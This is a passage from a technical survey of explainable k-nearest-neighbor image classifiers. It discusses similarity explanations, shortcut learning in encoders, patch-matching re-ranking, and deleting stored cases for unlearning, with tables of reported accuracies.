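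Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the number of features grows. How hard the other problems are depends on how the classifier measures distance. In the table, "fast" means the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the data when k is fixed.

| Distance | Closest counterfactual | Checking a sufficient reason, k = 1 | Checking a sufficient reason, k = 3 or more | Smallest sufficient reason |
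|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Fast | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| Sum of absolute differences (ℓ1) | NP-complete | Fast | coNP-complete | NP-hard |
| Number of yes/no features that differ (Hamming) | NP-complete | Fast | coNP-complete | NP-hard |

Nobody knows a method that is always fast for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems. The problem is easier with Euclidean distance because the points equally far from two cases form a straight line when there are two features, or a flat surface when there are more. The region where a given set of neighbors decides the vote therefore has flat sides, and a standard optimization method can find the point in it nearest the input. The program repeats this for every possible set of neighbors and keeps the closest result. The number of sets grows steeply with k, so this works only for small k.

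Despite these results, Barceló and colleagues could often compute explanations in practice. With k = 1, they handled datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases in under two minutes. In one example, a classifier trained on handwritten 4s and 9s correctly labeled a 4. Changing 13 of the image's 784 black-or-white pixels was enough to change the label to 9, and those pixels marked key differences between the shapes of the two digits.

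Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals are much less useful when they are computed on an encoder's embeddings. A sufficient reason would be a list of unnamed coordinates, and the closest counterfactual would be a new embedding that might not correspond to any image. To explain a match in terms of pixels or words, a method has to go back through the encoder.

### Tracing a similarity score back to the inputs

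Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, use a method called BiLRP to explain similarities measured by the dot product, which multiplies two embeddings coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Because the score depends on both inputs, BiLRP divides it among pairs of features, one from each input.

The division is exact when the encoder only multiplies its input by a matrix W:

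similarity = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xᵢ x′ⱼ

Here xᵢ is a feature of the first input, x′ⱼ is a feature of the second, and Wᵢ is the column of W that multiplies feature i. Suppose two photographs of garbage trucks have two features each, the truck's shape and a logo. The first photograph has the values (2, 1) and the second (1, 1). If the column for shape is (1, 0) and the column for the logo is (1, 2), the embeddings are (3, 2) and (2, 2), and their similarity is 10. It divides as follows:

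| | Second photograph: shape | Second photograph: logo |
|---|---|---|
| First photograph: shape | 2 | 2 |
| First photograph: logo | 1 | 5 |

Half of the similarity comes from the two logos. A third photograph, with the values (2, 0), shows a truck of exactly the same shape as the first but with no logo. Its similarity to the first is 6, so a search would rank it below the second photograph. Explaining that ranking requires comparing two tables like this one, because BiLRP explains one pair of inputs at a time.

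BiLRP starts from the similarity score and works backward through the encoder's layers, most of which are nonlinear. At each layer, it divides each activation pair's share of the score among the pairs in the layer below, according to how much they contributed. Storing a number for every pair of neurons would be infeasible in a large network, but Eberle and colleagues prove that tracing each embedding coordinate back separately for each input and then multiplying the results gives the same answer. They also prove that the shares add up to the original score in one common type of network, if it has no constant terms.

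A similarity score can be divided in many ways that add up to the right total, so a correct total does not show that the division is correct. To test BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues wrote a similarity rule by hand and trained a network to reproduce it exactly, so they knew what a correct explanation looked like. BiLRP came closer to the correct explanation than a simpler method based on second derivatives. This is good evidence for BiLRP, though a network that copies a simple rule may be easier to explain than a general-purpose encoder.

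*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers have since applied BiLRP to text encoders, and describes it as essentially a linear approximation of the model's computations around a reference input. BiLRP is therefore a post-hoc explanation. In a k-NN classifier that uses it, the vote is interpretable by design, but the explanation of why the neighbors were close could be wrong.

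### Right matches for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP to look for similar behavior in encoders trained without class labels. They embedded chest X-rays with PubMedCLIP, an encoder trained on medical images and their captions, and trained a classifier on the embeddings to detect COVID-19. All the positive X-rays and a few of the negative ones came from a collection on GitHub, while most of the negative ones came from an older collection of the US National Institutes of Health.

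The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It labeled every test image from the older collection correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%. It misclassified 40% of the negative GitHub images as COVID-19, though there were only 25 of them. BiLRP suggests a cause. When Kauffmann and colleagues used it to examine pairs of positive X-rays, they found that the similarity came from text-like annotations on both images, not from the lungs.

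Kauffmann and colleagues found similar problems in general-purpose encoders. CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching differently cropped and altered copies of the same picture, used the truck itself. In pictures of fish, all three responded to the people rather than the fish. They then measured the accuracy of linear classifiers on images where the logo or the person no longer helped identify the class.

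| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo added to every image | Fish | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP without its text-sensitive features | 85.2% | 85.0% | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The losses are moderate, and removing the features in an early layer that responded most to text nearly eliminated CLIP's loss on trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the problem more to the training methods than to the data. Text in an image helps CLIP match the image to its caption, and a model trained to match crops of the same photograph can often do so using only a person in the middle. A k-NN classifier on the same embeddings could lose more than these linear classifiers did, because it cannot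 learn to ignore a coordinate that responds to logos.

Distances between raw pixels can mislead in the same way. Kauffmann and colleagues also tested a detector of manufacturing defects that flags a product if its photograph is far from its nearest neighbors among photographs of good products. It missed 4% of defects. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out fine detail, it missed 26%. The detector had relied partly on pixel-level noise across the whole image. Without the noise, all the distances fell, and many defective products were no longer far enough from the good ones to be flagged. Blurring every image before the comparison fixed most of the problem.

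The most direct evidence about neighbors comes from pathology. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten encoders on about 2,000 small images of tissue from five types of cancer and five medical centers. Centers stain and scan tissue differently, which changes how the images look but is unrelated to the disease. For each image, they found the 50 nearest neighbors by cosine distance. Across all images, they divided the number of neighbors with the same cancer type by the number from the same center. A ratio below 1 means that an image's neighbors share its center more often than its cancer type.

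Nine of the ten encoders scored below 1, including Phikon-v2 at 0.74. The best, Virchow2, scored 1.2. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the center 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0%.

de Jong and colleagues also looked at k-NN classifications that were wrong. For each one, they collected the neighbors that had voted for the wrong cancer type and checked where they came from. They limited this analysis to two cancer types with images from all five centers, so an encoder that ignored the center would draw about 20% of these neighbors from the same center as the input. For Phikon-v2, the figure among the closest neighbors was over 95%. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes an attempt to make ten such encoders more robust by further training. It measures progress with a benchmark built on the same kind of ratio, which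 now covers 28 biological classes and 34 centers.

De Jong and colleagues had a record of each image's center, so they could count neighbors by center. BiLRP needs no such record, so it can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, but a person has to examine its explanations and recognize that an annotation is irrelevant. Developers can also find some shortcuts by reading through the neighbors themselves.

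### When a class shrinks toward a point

Encoders trained with class labels have another problem. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks that already classified nearly all their training images correctly. Across three network designs and seven image datasets, the last-layer embeddings of each class kept moving closer to their average. The networks' decisions came to match a rule that picks the class whose average embedding is nearest.

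If this collapse were complete, every case in a class would have the same embedding, and the "nearest" case would be an arbitrary member of the class. Near-collapse makes the vote weights almost equal. Suppose all the cases in a class lie within 0.01 of their average, and a new input lies at a distance of 1 from that average. The input's distances to the cases then range from 0.99 to 1.01, and their weights under the DWAC formula range from 0.375 to 0.361. The case shown first has only 4% more weight than the one shown last.

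The order of the neighbors could still be meaningful if the small remaining differences reflect the content of the images. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and training a network on the five merged labels. The embeddings collapsed into five groups, but clustering without labels could still separate the two original classes within each group. A linear classifier trained on the labels recovered by clustering reached 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about the same as a network trained on them from the start.

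The order within a class can carry information, but Yang and colleagues report limits. The structure within classes appeared in two types of network but not in a third, VGG. It was also weaker when the merged classes were alike. With natural groupings of CIFAR-100 classes, the network separated bicycles from buses but mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. A user who wants to know why the system retrieved one crab and not another is asking about even finer differences.

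Hanawa and colleagues also merged classes for their subclass check, but their results were less encouraging. Last-layer cosine failed the check more than a third of the time, although they had confirmed that their networks could tell the original classes apart. Their networks and data differed from Yang and colleagues', and they judged one retrieved case at a time, as a user looking at a single neighbor does, whereas a clustering program pools evidence from thousands. The nearest case from a class-trained encoder is therefore decent evidence for the class and weaker evidence of closer resemblance.

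Training an encoder without class labels does not directly push cases of the same class together. But the pathology results show that such an encoder may order the cases by something irrelevant instead.

### How much a transparent vote is worth

Card and colleagues call their classifier's mechanism "far more transparent" than that of a softmax model, arguing that the weights let a user examine the basis of a prediction and judge whether it is reasonable. Critics can reply that this only moves the opacity from the last layer into the distances.

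A linear probe is as easy to compute by hand as k-NN, but k-NN has the advantage of adding up labeled examples, which people can look at, question and delete. De Jong and colleagues could trace each mistake to particular neighbors and find out where those came from, which a linear probe would not have allowed.

The neighbors' vote doesn't show whether an X-ray matched others because of the lungs or because of the writing in the corner. A k-NN classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings might retrieve ten positive cases for a positive patient, and their unanimous vote would be correct. A doctor who saw ten X-rays of diseased lungs would naturally assume that the disease had made them similar, even if the writing had. Showing the cases could therefore give the doctor more confidence in the encoder than showing only a probability, even though the doctor would have no better reason for it.

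The critics are right about what remains hidden, but the vote makes the hidden part easier to test. A developer can cover the writing on the X-ray, embed the image again and repeat the search. If the neighbors change, the writing probably mattered, although covering it may also have affected the embedding. Such tests only cover features that somebody thinks to check. Comparing images patch by patch is another partial remedy, since it at least shows the user which regions the system matched.

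## Re-ranking neighbors by matching image patches

When an object is small, a whole-image embedding can mostly reflect the background. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) shows a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, that a k-NN classifier labeled as a parachute because the clouds and blue sky resembled parachute scenes. The encoder, the image network ResNet-50, computes an embedding for each patch of a 7×7 grid over the photograph, then averages the 49 patch embeddings into one, so a goat that fills three patches has little effect on the result.

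After an initial retrieval, the EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr classifiers compare patch embeddings to choose which neighbors vote. The matched patches also serve as the explanation, so a user can see which regions the classifier compared.

### From fifty candidates to twenty votes

Both classifiers follow three steps:

1. Find the 50 training images closest to the input by cosine distance between whole-image embeddings.
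2. Re-rank these 50 by how well their patches match the input's, counting only five pairs of patches per image.
3. Let the 20 best-ranked images vote, with one vote each.

A quick first search saves time by limiting the slower re-ranking to a small set of candidates. *ILIAS* (2025), a benchmark for finding particular objects in very large image collections, describes the same two-step approach. Even with only 50 candidates, re-ranking took EMD-Corr about 2.2 seconds per ImageNet image and CHM-Corr about 10.6 seconds, while a fast k-NN search took less than 0.02 seconds.

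EMD-Corr compares two images by the Earth Mover's Distance, the least work needed to move a set of piles of earth into a set of holes. Each patch of the input is a pile and each patch of the training image is a hole. A patch gets a bigger pile or hole if its embedding is similar to the other image's whole-image embedding. Moving earth costs the amount moved times the cosine distance between the two patches. Suppose each image has only two patches:

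| | Hole: head (holds 0.6) | Hole: branch (holds 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Pile: head (0.7) | Distance 0.1, moves 0.6 | Distance 0.8, moves 0.1 |
| Pile: sky (0.3) | Distance 0.9, moves 0 | Distance 0.5, moves 0.3 |

This plan has the smallest total, 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.29. With real images, the algorithm searches for the plan with the smallest total over all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs. EMD-Corr then keeps the five pairs that move the most earth and adds up only their contributions to the total. If it kept two pairs in the example, they would be head with head and sky with branch, for a distance of 0.21.

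CHM-Corr first pairs patches using a second network, Convolutional Hough Matching (CHM), which other researchers had trained to find corresponding points in two photographs. For each of the input's 49 patches, CHM picks one patch in the training image. CHM-Corr then discards the input patches that have little in common with the training image as a whole, computes the cosine similarity of the remaining pairs from their ResNet-50 embeddings, and adds up the five highest values.

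### Accuracy on ordinary and altered images

Nguyen and colleagues tested both classifiers on ImageNet and four variants of it. ImageNet-R contains artworks and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. DAmageNet adds subtle changes meant to fool classifiers. Adversarial Patch adds a small circular picture designed to make ResNet-50 classify the image as a toaster. They also tested the classifiers on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, using one encoder trained on ImageNet and another trained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. All figures are percentages.

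| Test images | ResNet-50 | Plain k-NN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| DAmageNet | 5.93 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| Adversarial Patch | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |
| CUB, ImageNet encoder | – | 54.72 | 60.29 | 53.65 |
| CUB, iNaturalist encoder | 85.83 | 85.46 | 84.98 | 83.27 |

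ResNet-50 does best on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but both patch classifiers beat it on the altered sets. The largest gain is 4.8 points, for CHM-Corr on Adversarial Patch. Plain k-NN already gains 4.3 of those points, and matching patches adds less than 0.6. Across the altered sets, matching patches improves on plain k-NN by at most 1.6 points, on ImageNet-R. The attack used to create Adversarial Patch targeted ResNet-50's own output, so an attack aimed at the neighbor vote might shrink the advantage, as stronger tests did for DkNN.

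Smaller tests on 5,000 images each were less favorable. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, EMD-Corr tied with ResNet-50, and CHM-Corr was about a point behind. On slightly blurred ImageNet photographs, plain k-NN and both patch classifiers had the same accuracy, 0.4 points below ResNet-50's.

The two CUB rows suggest that matching patches helps when the whole-image embedding is poorly suited to the task. EMD-Corr scored 5.6 points higher than plain k-NN with the ImageNet encoder, but half a point lower with the encoder trained on wildlife. CHM-Corr scored lower than plain k-NN with both encoders.

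Limiting the comparison to five pairs had little effect on accuracy. When EMD-Corr used all 2,401 pairs, its accuracy was 74.59% on ImageNet and 85.42% on CUB with the wildlife encoder, close to the figures in the table. Nguyen and colleagues chose five because nine or more pairs made the picture too crowded to read and three gave users too little information. Giving every patch the same weight had a larger effect, lowering accuracy on CUB to 79.72%.

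Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people could choose better patches. A variant called CHM-Corr+ compares five parts that bird guides use for identification: the beak, neck, right wing, right foot and tail. With the wildlife encoder, it scored 81.5%, compared with 83.3% for the five patches that CHM-Corr chose automatically. Using 10 or 15 expert-defined points raised the score only to about 82.3%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the automatic patches are more important, but note that they don't necessarily cover the bird. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the background, such as water or reeds, which can be a clue to the species. CHM-Corr+ is also at a disadvantage when a part is hidden, because it then has fewer than five patches to compare. The patches that work best with this encoder may also differ from the features that make a bird recognizable.

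### How much the patch pairs explain

Nguyen and colleagues call their method "inherently interpretable" because it retrieves the patches first and then uses them to decide. In *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability*, Shrack, Haucke and colleagues (2025) instead use PAIR-X to draw matching regions after a model has scored two images as similar. These drawings can still add information. In tests on recognizing individual animals and buildings, they looked more plausible for correct matches than for wrong ones with the same similarity score.

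In EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, patch matches affect the prediction only by determining which 20 of the 50 candidates vote, and each vote counts equally. If 41 of the candidates are ibexes, at least 11 of the 20 voters must be ibexes, so "ibex" wins however the patches match. The whole-image search has then settled the prediction, and the patch pairs shown to the user did not affect it. Many images are probably this easy. In a test of plain k-NN on ImageNet, all 20 neighbors had the same label for 37% of the images. If the image shows an ibex but none of the 50 candidates does, no patch match can produce the right answer.

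The display is also selective. It shows at most five of the voting images, all from the predicted class, with five pairs each, so the user sees up to 25 of the 250 pairs that the classifier scored. With EMD-Corr, the five pairs in each image also depend on pairs that are not displayed, because the optimal plan covers all 2,401 pairs. In the example, 0.1 of the earth from the input's head patch went to the branch because the hole for the head was full.

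A box drawn around a patch can also mislead, because by the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, each patch embedding reflects pixels outside its square as well as those inside. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, study this problem in part-prototype networks, which compare patches with learned vectors. They change only the pixels outside the highlighted box, choosing the changes that most reduce the score for the region inside it. If the score falls, pixels outside the box contributed to it. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr take their patch embeddings from the same late stage of a similar network, so a box around the ibex's horns does not show that the horns produced the match. A developer could run the same test on them by altering everything outside the five patches and ranking the candidates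 again.

Even if the match was due to the horns, the user still wouldn't know whether their curve or their color mattered. Matching patches narrows the comparison to a smaller region but, as with whole images, doesn't explain why the embeddings are similar.

### Training a network to compare images

The cosine distances in EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr were not trained to separate classes that look alike. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains a comparator network to do this. The network takes two images and outputs a score from 0 to 1 for whether they belong to the same class. Like EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, it uses 49 patch embeddings per image, but it mixes them through attention layers and does not output a list of matched patches.

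The researchers used an ordinary trained classifier to choose the training pairs. They paired each training image with its ten nearest neighbors from the same class. They then took the classifier's ten most probable classes for the image and paired it with the nearest neighbor from each wrong class among them. These wrong-class neighbors are the most likely to cause mistakes. Final accuracy on CUB was 88.59% with these pairs and 86.55% when the wrong-class images came from random classes.

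To classify a new image, the system takes the classifier's ten most probable classes and retrieves the nearest training image from each. These ten images are the "probable-class nearest neighbors" that give PCNN its name. The system multiplies each class's probability by the comparator's score for its image and predicts the class with the highest product. For example, if the classifier gives Caspian tern 0.5 and elegant tern 0.3, and the comparator scores their images 0.2 and 0.9, the products are 0.10 and 0.27, so the prediction changes to elegant tern.

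On CUB, this raised the accuracy of the best classifier from 85.83% to 88.59%, well above EMD-Corr's 84.98%. Weaker bird classifiers gained up to 11.8 points. The gains were smaller for car models (up to 3.0 points) and dog breeds (up to 1.0). The classifier's own probabilities were important to the product, since ranking the ten classes by the comparator's score alone lowered accuracy on dogs, in one case from 78.75% to 75.34%.

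Nguyen, Chen and colleagues also ranked the ten bird classes by untrained similarity. Cosine similarity between whole images reached 60.20% accuracy and the Earth Mover's Distance between patches reached 54.83%, compared with 87.72% for the trained comparator alone. They take this as evidence that training on pairs is essential. However, the 60.20% is hard to reconcile with the 85.46% that plain k-NN reached with the same encoder, so the comparison may exaggerate how badly untrained similarity does.

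A comparator can also improve a classifier it was not trained with. Pairing a small network with the comparator built on the best bird classifier raised the network's accuracy from 60.2% to 83.6%. But the comparator alone, choosing among the small network's ten most probable classes, scored 84.4%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the comparator, which had started from a much better encoder.

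PCNN gives up some transparency for this accuracy. Its output depends on both the retrieved images' scores and the classifier's probabilities, and a class outside the classifier's top ten cannot win. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows how the labels are re-ranked "but not how they are initially predicted". But PCNN is faster than matching patches, taking about 0.06 seconds per bird image compared with 1.9 for EMD-Corr.

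### Patches from newer encoders

Patch embeddings from the encoder DINOv2 often match the same part of an object across photographs without further training. *Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to classify images. The method separates the object from its background, divides it into 8 or 12 segments and averages the patch embeddings in each. It does the same for ten representative images of every class. A segment of the input and a segment of a representative image match if each is the other's nearest neighbor, and the method predicts the class with the most matches.

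Every displayed match is a vote, unlike in EMD-Corr, so a user can check the result by counting. Wickstrøm and colleagues did not weight the matches by distance because users would then have to interpret a number with no obvious meaning. This lowers accuracy. The table compares their method with KMEx, which picks the class of the single nearest representative image.

| Encoder and test images | Nearest image (KMEx) | Counting matches |
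|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, birds (CUB) | 85.0% | 82.2% |
| DINOv2, car models | 59.4% | 44.8% |
| DINOv2, pet breeds | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| CLIP, car models | 68.3% | 64.0% |

Better encoders do not guarantee more meaningful matches. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *INSID3*, found that DINOv3 patches match partly by their position in the picture. A patch on the left of one photograph tends to resemble patches on the left of another, whatever they show, especially where the picture contains little besides plain background. The effect is much weaker in DINOv2. They fed DINOv3 an image of pure noise to find the directions in the embedding that encode position. Removing those directions improved the matching of corresponding points by up to 6.6 percentage points. Without this correction, a classifier that displays DINOv3 patch pairs could show a user two patches that matched because both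 were in the top left corner.

Patch matching still helps strong encoders when the task is to recognize one particular object. Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, tested this on photographs of 306 small bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław, many of them nearly alike. To imitate a visitor's photograph, the search excluded all pictures by the photographer who took the input. The system found the ten statues with the highest whole-image similarity, then counted the points that a separate matching network lined up between the photographs. It added a weighted version of this count to the whole-image score.

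The best matching network raised accuracy from 81.8% to 85.5% with DINOv2, and another raised it from 85.2% to 87.2% with DINOv3. SIFT, an older hand-designed matching method, made no measurable difference. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen had avoided such blends because they make it harder to see how much a given patch contributed. The first search also limits re-ranking, as it does for EMD-Corr. For 107 of the 1,157 test photographs, DINOv2's ten candidates did not include the right statue, so even perfect patch matching could not have raised its accuracy above 90.8%.

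## Changing behavior by adding or removing stored cases

Editing the memory changes which cases are available for every later input, whereas matching patches changes which cases vote on one input. A developer can control a classifier this way, for example by adding a class or deleting a photograph that its owner wants removed. Edits can also be used to test whether an explanation is faithful. If the displayed cases determined the output, deleting them should change it predictably.

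### Predicting the effect of a deletion

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of mushrooms by a plain majority vote with k = 3. For one photograph, the five nearest cases are labeled, from nearest to farthest, edible, poisonous, edible, poisonous and edible. The first three count toward the vote, so "edible" wins two to one. If one of these three is deleted, the next nearest case replaces it, as in the loan example.

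| Deleted | Cases that vote | Edible | Poisonous | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | Edible |
| Case 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 2 | Poisonous |
| Case 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 | Edible |
| Case 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | Edible |
| Cases 1 and 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 1 | Edible |

Deleting case 1 flips the prediction, but deleting case 2 does not, because another poisonous mushroom replaces it. Case 4 has no vote in the original prediction, but it affects the result when case 1 is deleted. A user who sees only the three voting cases therefore sees all the cases that produced the output but can't predict the effect of deleting one of them. Showing the next few nearest cases would solve this. The problem does not arise when every stored case votes, as in DWAC, because no new voter replaces the deleted one.

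Deleting one stored case takes at most one vote from the winning label and gives at most one to a rival. A lead of three votes therefore survives any single deletion, and a unanimous vote of 20 neighbors survives any nine. Even if the label doesn't change, the deleted case may still have contributed to the original prediction. To test faithfulness, a person calculates the new vote in advance and compares it with the classifier's actual vote. A k-NN classifier with a fixed encoder always passes this test.

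### Adding classes without training

A classifier with an ordinary final layer has one output per class, so adding a class requires more training. Geirhos and colleagues instead added images from 64 new classes to a memory that already held the ImageNet training set. The new classes came from NINCO, a dataset designed not to overlap with ImageNet. They kept the DINOv2 ViT-L/14 encoder fixed, and the classifier now had to choose among 1,064 labels.

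With rank voting, the classifier correctly labeled 87.4% of the test images from the new classes, and its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 83.6%. Across the voting rules, ImageNet accuracy changed by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The NINCO images lay farther from their nearest neighbors than ordinary ImageNet test images, which probably explains why the new cases rarely displaced the old ones. The method still depends on the encoder separating classes that nobody had in mind when training it, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that very different kinds of images may require a new encoder.

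They also simulated the discovery of a species, using photographs of 10,000 species of plants and animals. The memory held 50 photographs of every species except one, and they added photographs of the missing species step by step. Before they added any, the system already placed the new species in the right genus 35.2% of the time, because its relatives were in memory. Adding five to ten photographs substantially improved accuracy on the species itself.

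Adding more cases of existing classes also helps. Geirhos and colleagues expanded the memory toward a billion images, and accuracy on artworks and cartoons rose from 62.8% to 73.7%. Nobody had labeled these images for the purpose, so another network, ViT-22B, supplied the labels. This weakens the explanation because a retrieved image's label may itself be a network's guess, so users need to know which labels came from people.

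*Memory-Modular Classification* (2025) also handles new classes by replacing the contents of its memory of images and text. But its network blends the retrieved items into the input's features before classifying, so a user cannot count votes or work out the effect of an edit by hand.

### Deleting cases to forget them

People sometimes have a right to have their data removed, as when a patient withdraws from a clinical study. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model, and the result is judged against a model retrained from scratch without them. Most methods adjust the network's weights, which can have side effects. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) found that common methods can harm predictions on examples that resemble the deleted ones, even when the model looks close to a retrained one on average.

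With a k-NN classifier, a developer can delete the case. This may change predictions on similar inputs, as with the mushrooms, but if the encoder did not train on the case, the result is exactly the classifier the developer would have built without it. Geirhos and colleagues describe this kind of unlearning as fast, complete and harmless to the remaining data.

They caution that if the encoder trained on the deleted image, the image also influenced the encoder's weights, and unlearning it is as hard as for any other network. They suggest training the encoder on safe, public images and keeping private ones only in the memory, perhaps on the user's own device.

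A classifier can still label deleted images correctly after unlearning them. Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, removed a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained their model from scratch. It still classified 92% of the removed images correctly, because it had learned from similar ones. Someone who checks a deletion by submitting the deleted photograph and looking at the label could easily conclude that the deletion had failed.

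### An encoder that never trained on photographs

A person shown in a public photograph may later object to its use. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, therefore trained an encoder only on procedural images, which are abstract shapes and textures generated by short graphics programs. Their best recipe uses the colors of one generated image to make a mask, combines two other images through it, and then blends the results. The real photographs are stored only in the memory, where a developer can delete them.

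The table gives k-NN accuracy for encoders of the same size and design that differ in their training images.

| Encoder's training images | Flowers | Birds (CUB) | Food | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.4% | 55.2% | 64.5% | 68.9% |
| Places (photographs of scenes) | 59.5% | 19.1% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| Procedural images, best recipe | 75.2% | 27.1% | 48.7% | 37.9% |
| None (random weights) | 11.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 1.8% |

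The procedural encoder beat the one trained on Places at recognizing flowers, birds and food. On ImageNet it was 9 points behind Places and 31 points behind the encoder trained on ImageNet itself. The ImageNet encoder learned from the same images that its memory holds, so deleting an image from memory doesn't remove its influence on the encoder. The 31 points are therefore roughly the accuracy a developer gives up for clean deletion in this comparison. The procedural encoder is also small, and its 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet is far below the 83.6% that Geirhos and colleagues reached with DINOv2.

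Results on medical images were better. On seven of ten datasets, a procedural encoder matched or beat the best result the datasets' creators had published. That count uses the best of five procedural encoders for each dataset, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace the remaining errors to objects whose parts look different from one another. An encoder trained on photographs learns that a wheel's hub and spokes belong together, but the procedural encoder has never processed a wheel and gives them dissimilar embeddings. For a photograph of a balance with a dial, it retrieved an image of the wrong class with similar-looking regions, a match that a user may find reasonable.

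Because the encoder is independent of the stored photographs, the researchers could measure the effect of each one without retraining. They removed real images from the memory one at a time and checked whether any prediction on the ImageNet test images changed. Fewer than 0.6% of the stored images changed any prediction when removed. They describe the other images as private, since the predictions are the same with or without them. But this result covers only the inputs they tested. If someone submitted a copy of a stored photograph, the classifier would retrieve that photograph first, and its vote might decide the label.

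The running costs differ from those of a linear probe:

- **Setup.** Embedding the ImageNet training set took 1.5 GPU-hours, while training a linear classifier took four GPU-days, about 64 times as much.
- **Prediction.** Classifying 50,000 images took about four minutes with k-NN and just under two with the linear classifier. Specialized search software would narrow the gap.
- **Storage.** The embeddings take up about 2 GB, roughly 1,000 times as much as the linear classifier.

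The 2 GB figure includes only the embeddings. A system that shows users the retrieved photographs must store those too, and a developer who deletes a case must delete both its embedding and its photograph.

### Memories inside a network

Some networks read from a memory of training examples and also learn from those examples through their weights. Laguna and colleagues built one called MUNKEY. For each training image, it stores an embedding from a fixed encoder and a learned vector called a token. To classify an input, it finds the nearest embeddings and runs the input through the network once with each neighbor's token. It then averages the outputs, giving closer neighbors more weight.

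Deleting an image means deleting its embedding and token, which takes almost no time. Methods that adjust weights took between 106 seconds and 32 minutes on CIFAR-10. After 10% of the training images were removed, MUNKEY was also more accurate than plain k-NN, with 81.1% versus 74.6% on skin diseases and 92.6% versus 91.1% on CIFAR-10.

The gain in accuracy makes deletion less certain, because the network's weights did learn from the deleted images. Training encourages the network to keep details of individual images in their tokens, but Laguna and colleagues say this is not a strict formal guarantee. They tested whether an attacker could tell which images the network had trained on. Without the tokens, the attack did about as well as guessing. They also repeated the experiments with an encoder trained on a separate fifth of the data, in case a general-purpose encoder had already trained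 on the same images.

One of their examples resembles the mushroom table. When the network classified a training image that was due for deletion, the most heavily weighted of the four neighbors was the image itself. After the deletion, another image took its place and the prediction changed. Unlike in the mushroom table, the new prediction could not be calculated from the neighbors' labels, because the output depends on how the network combines each token with the input.

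*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) tests more directly how much such a network depends on its memory. Its network, V-HMN, stores vectors computed from training images in two memories, a local one for small regions and a global one for whole images. At each stage, it retrieves a weighted average of the stored vectors and moves the input's features toward that average. An ordinary linear classifier then produces the output. The researchers kept the weights fixed and disrupted the memories in five ways. The table gives the share of test predictions that changed.

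| Disruption | CIFAR-10, plain training | CIFAR-10, strong augmentation | CIFAR-100, plain training | CIFAR-100, strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local memory off | 70.9% | 4.0% | 41.7% | 14.5% |
| Global memory off | 3.4% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 6.0% |
| Both off | 75.3% | 4.0% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| Stored vectors shuffled | 50.8% | 19.3% | 51.2% | 26.8% |
| Random vectors retrieved | 23.3% | 28.8% | 39.4% | 28.2% |
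| *Accuracy, memory intact* | 91.1% | 93.6% | 65.5% | 75.9% |

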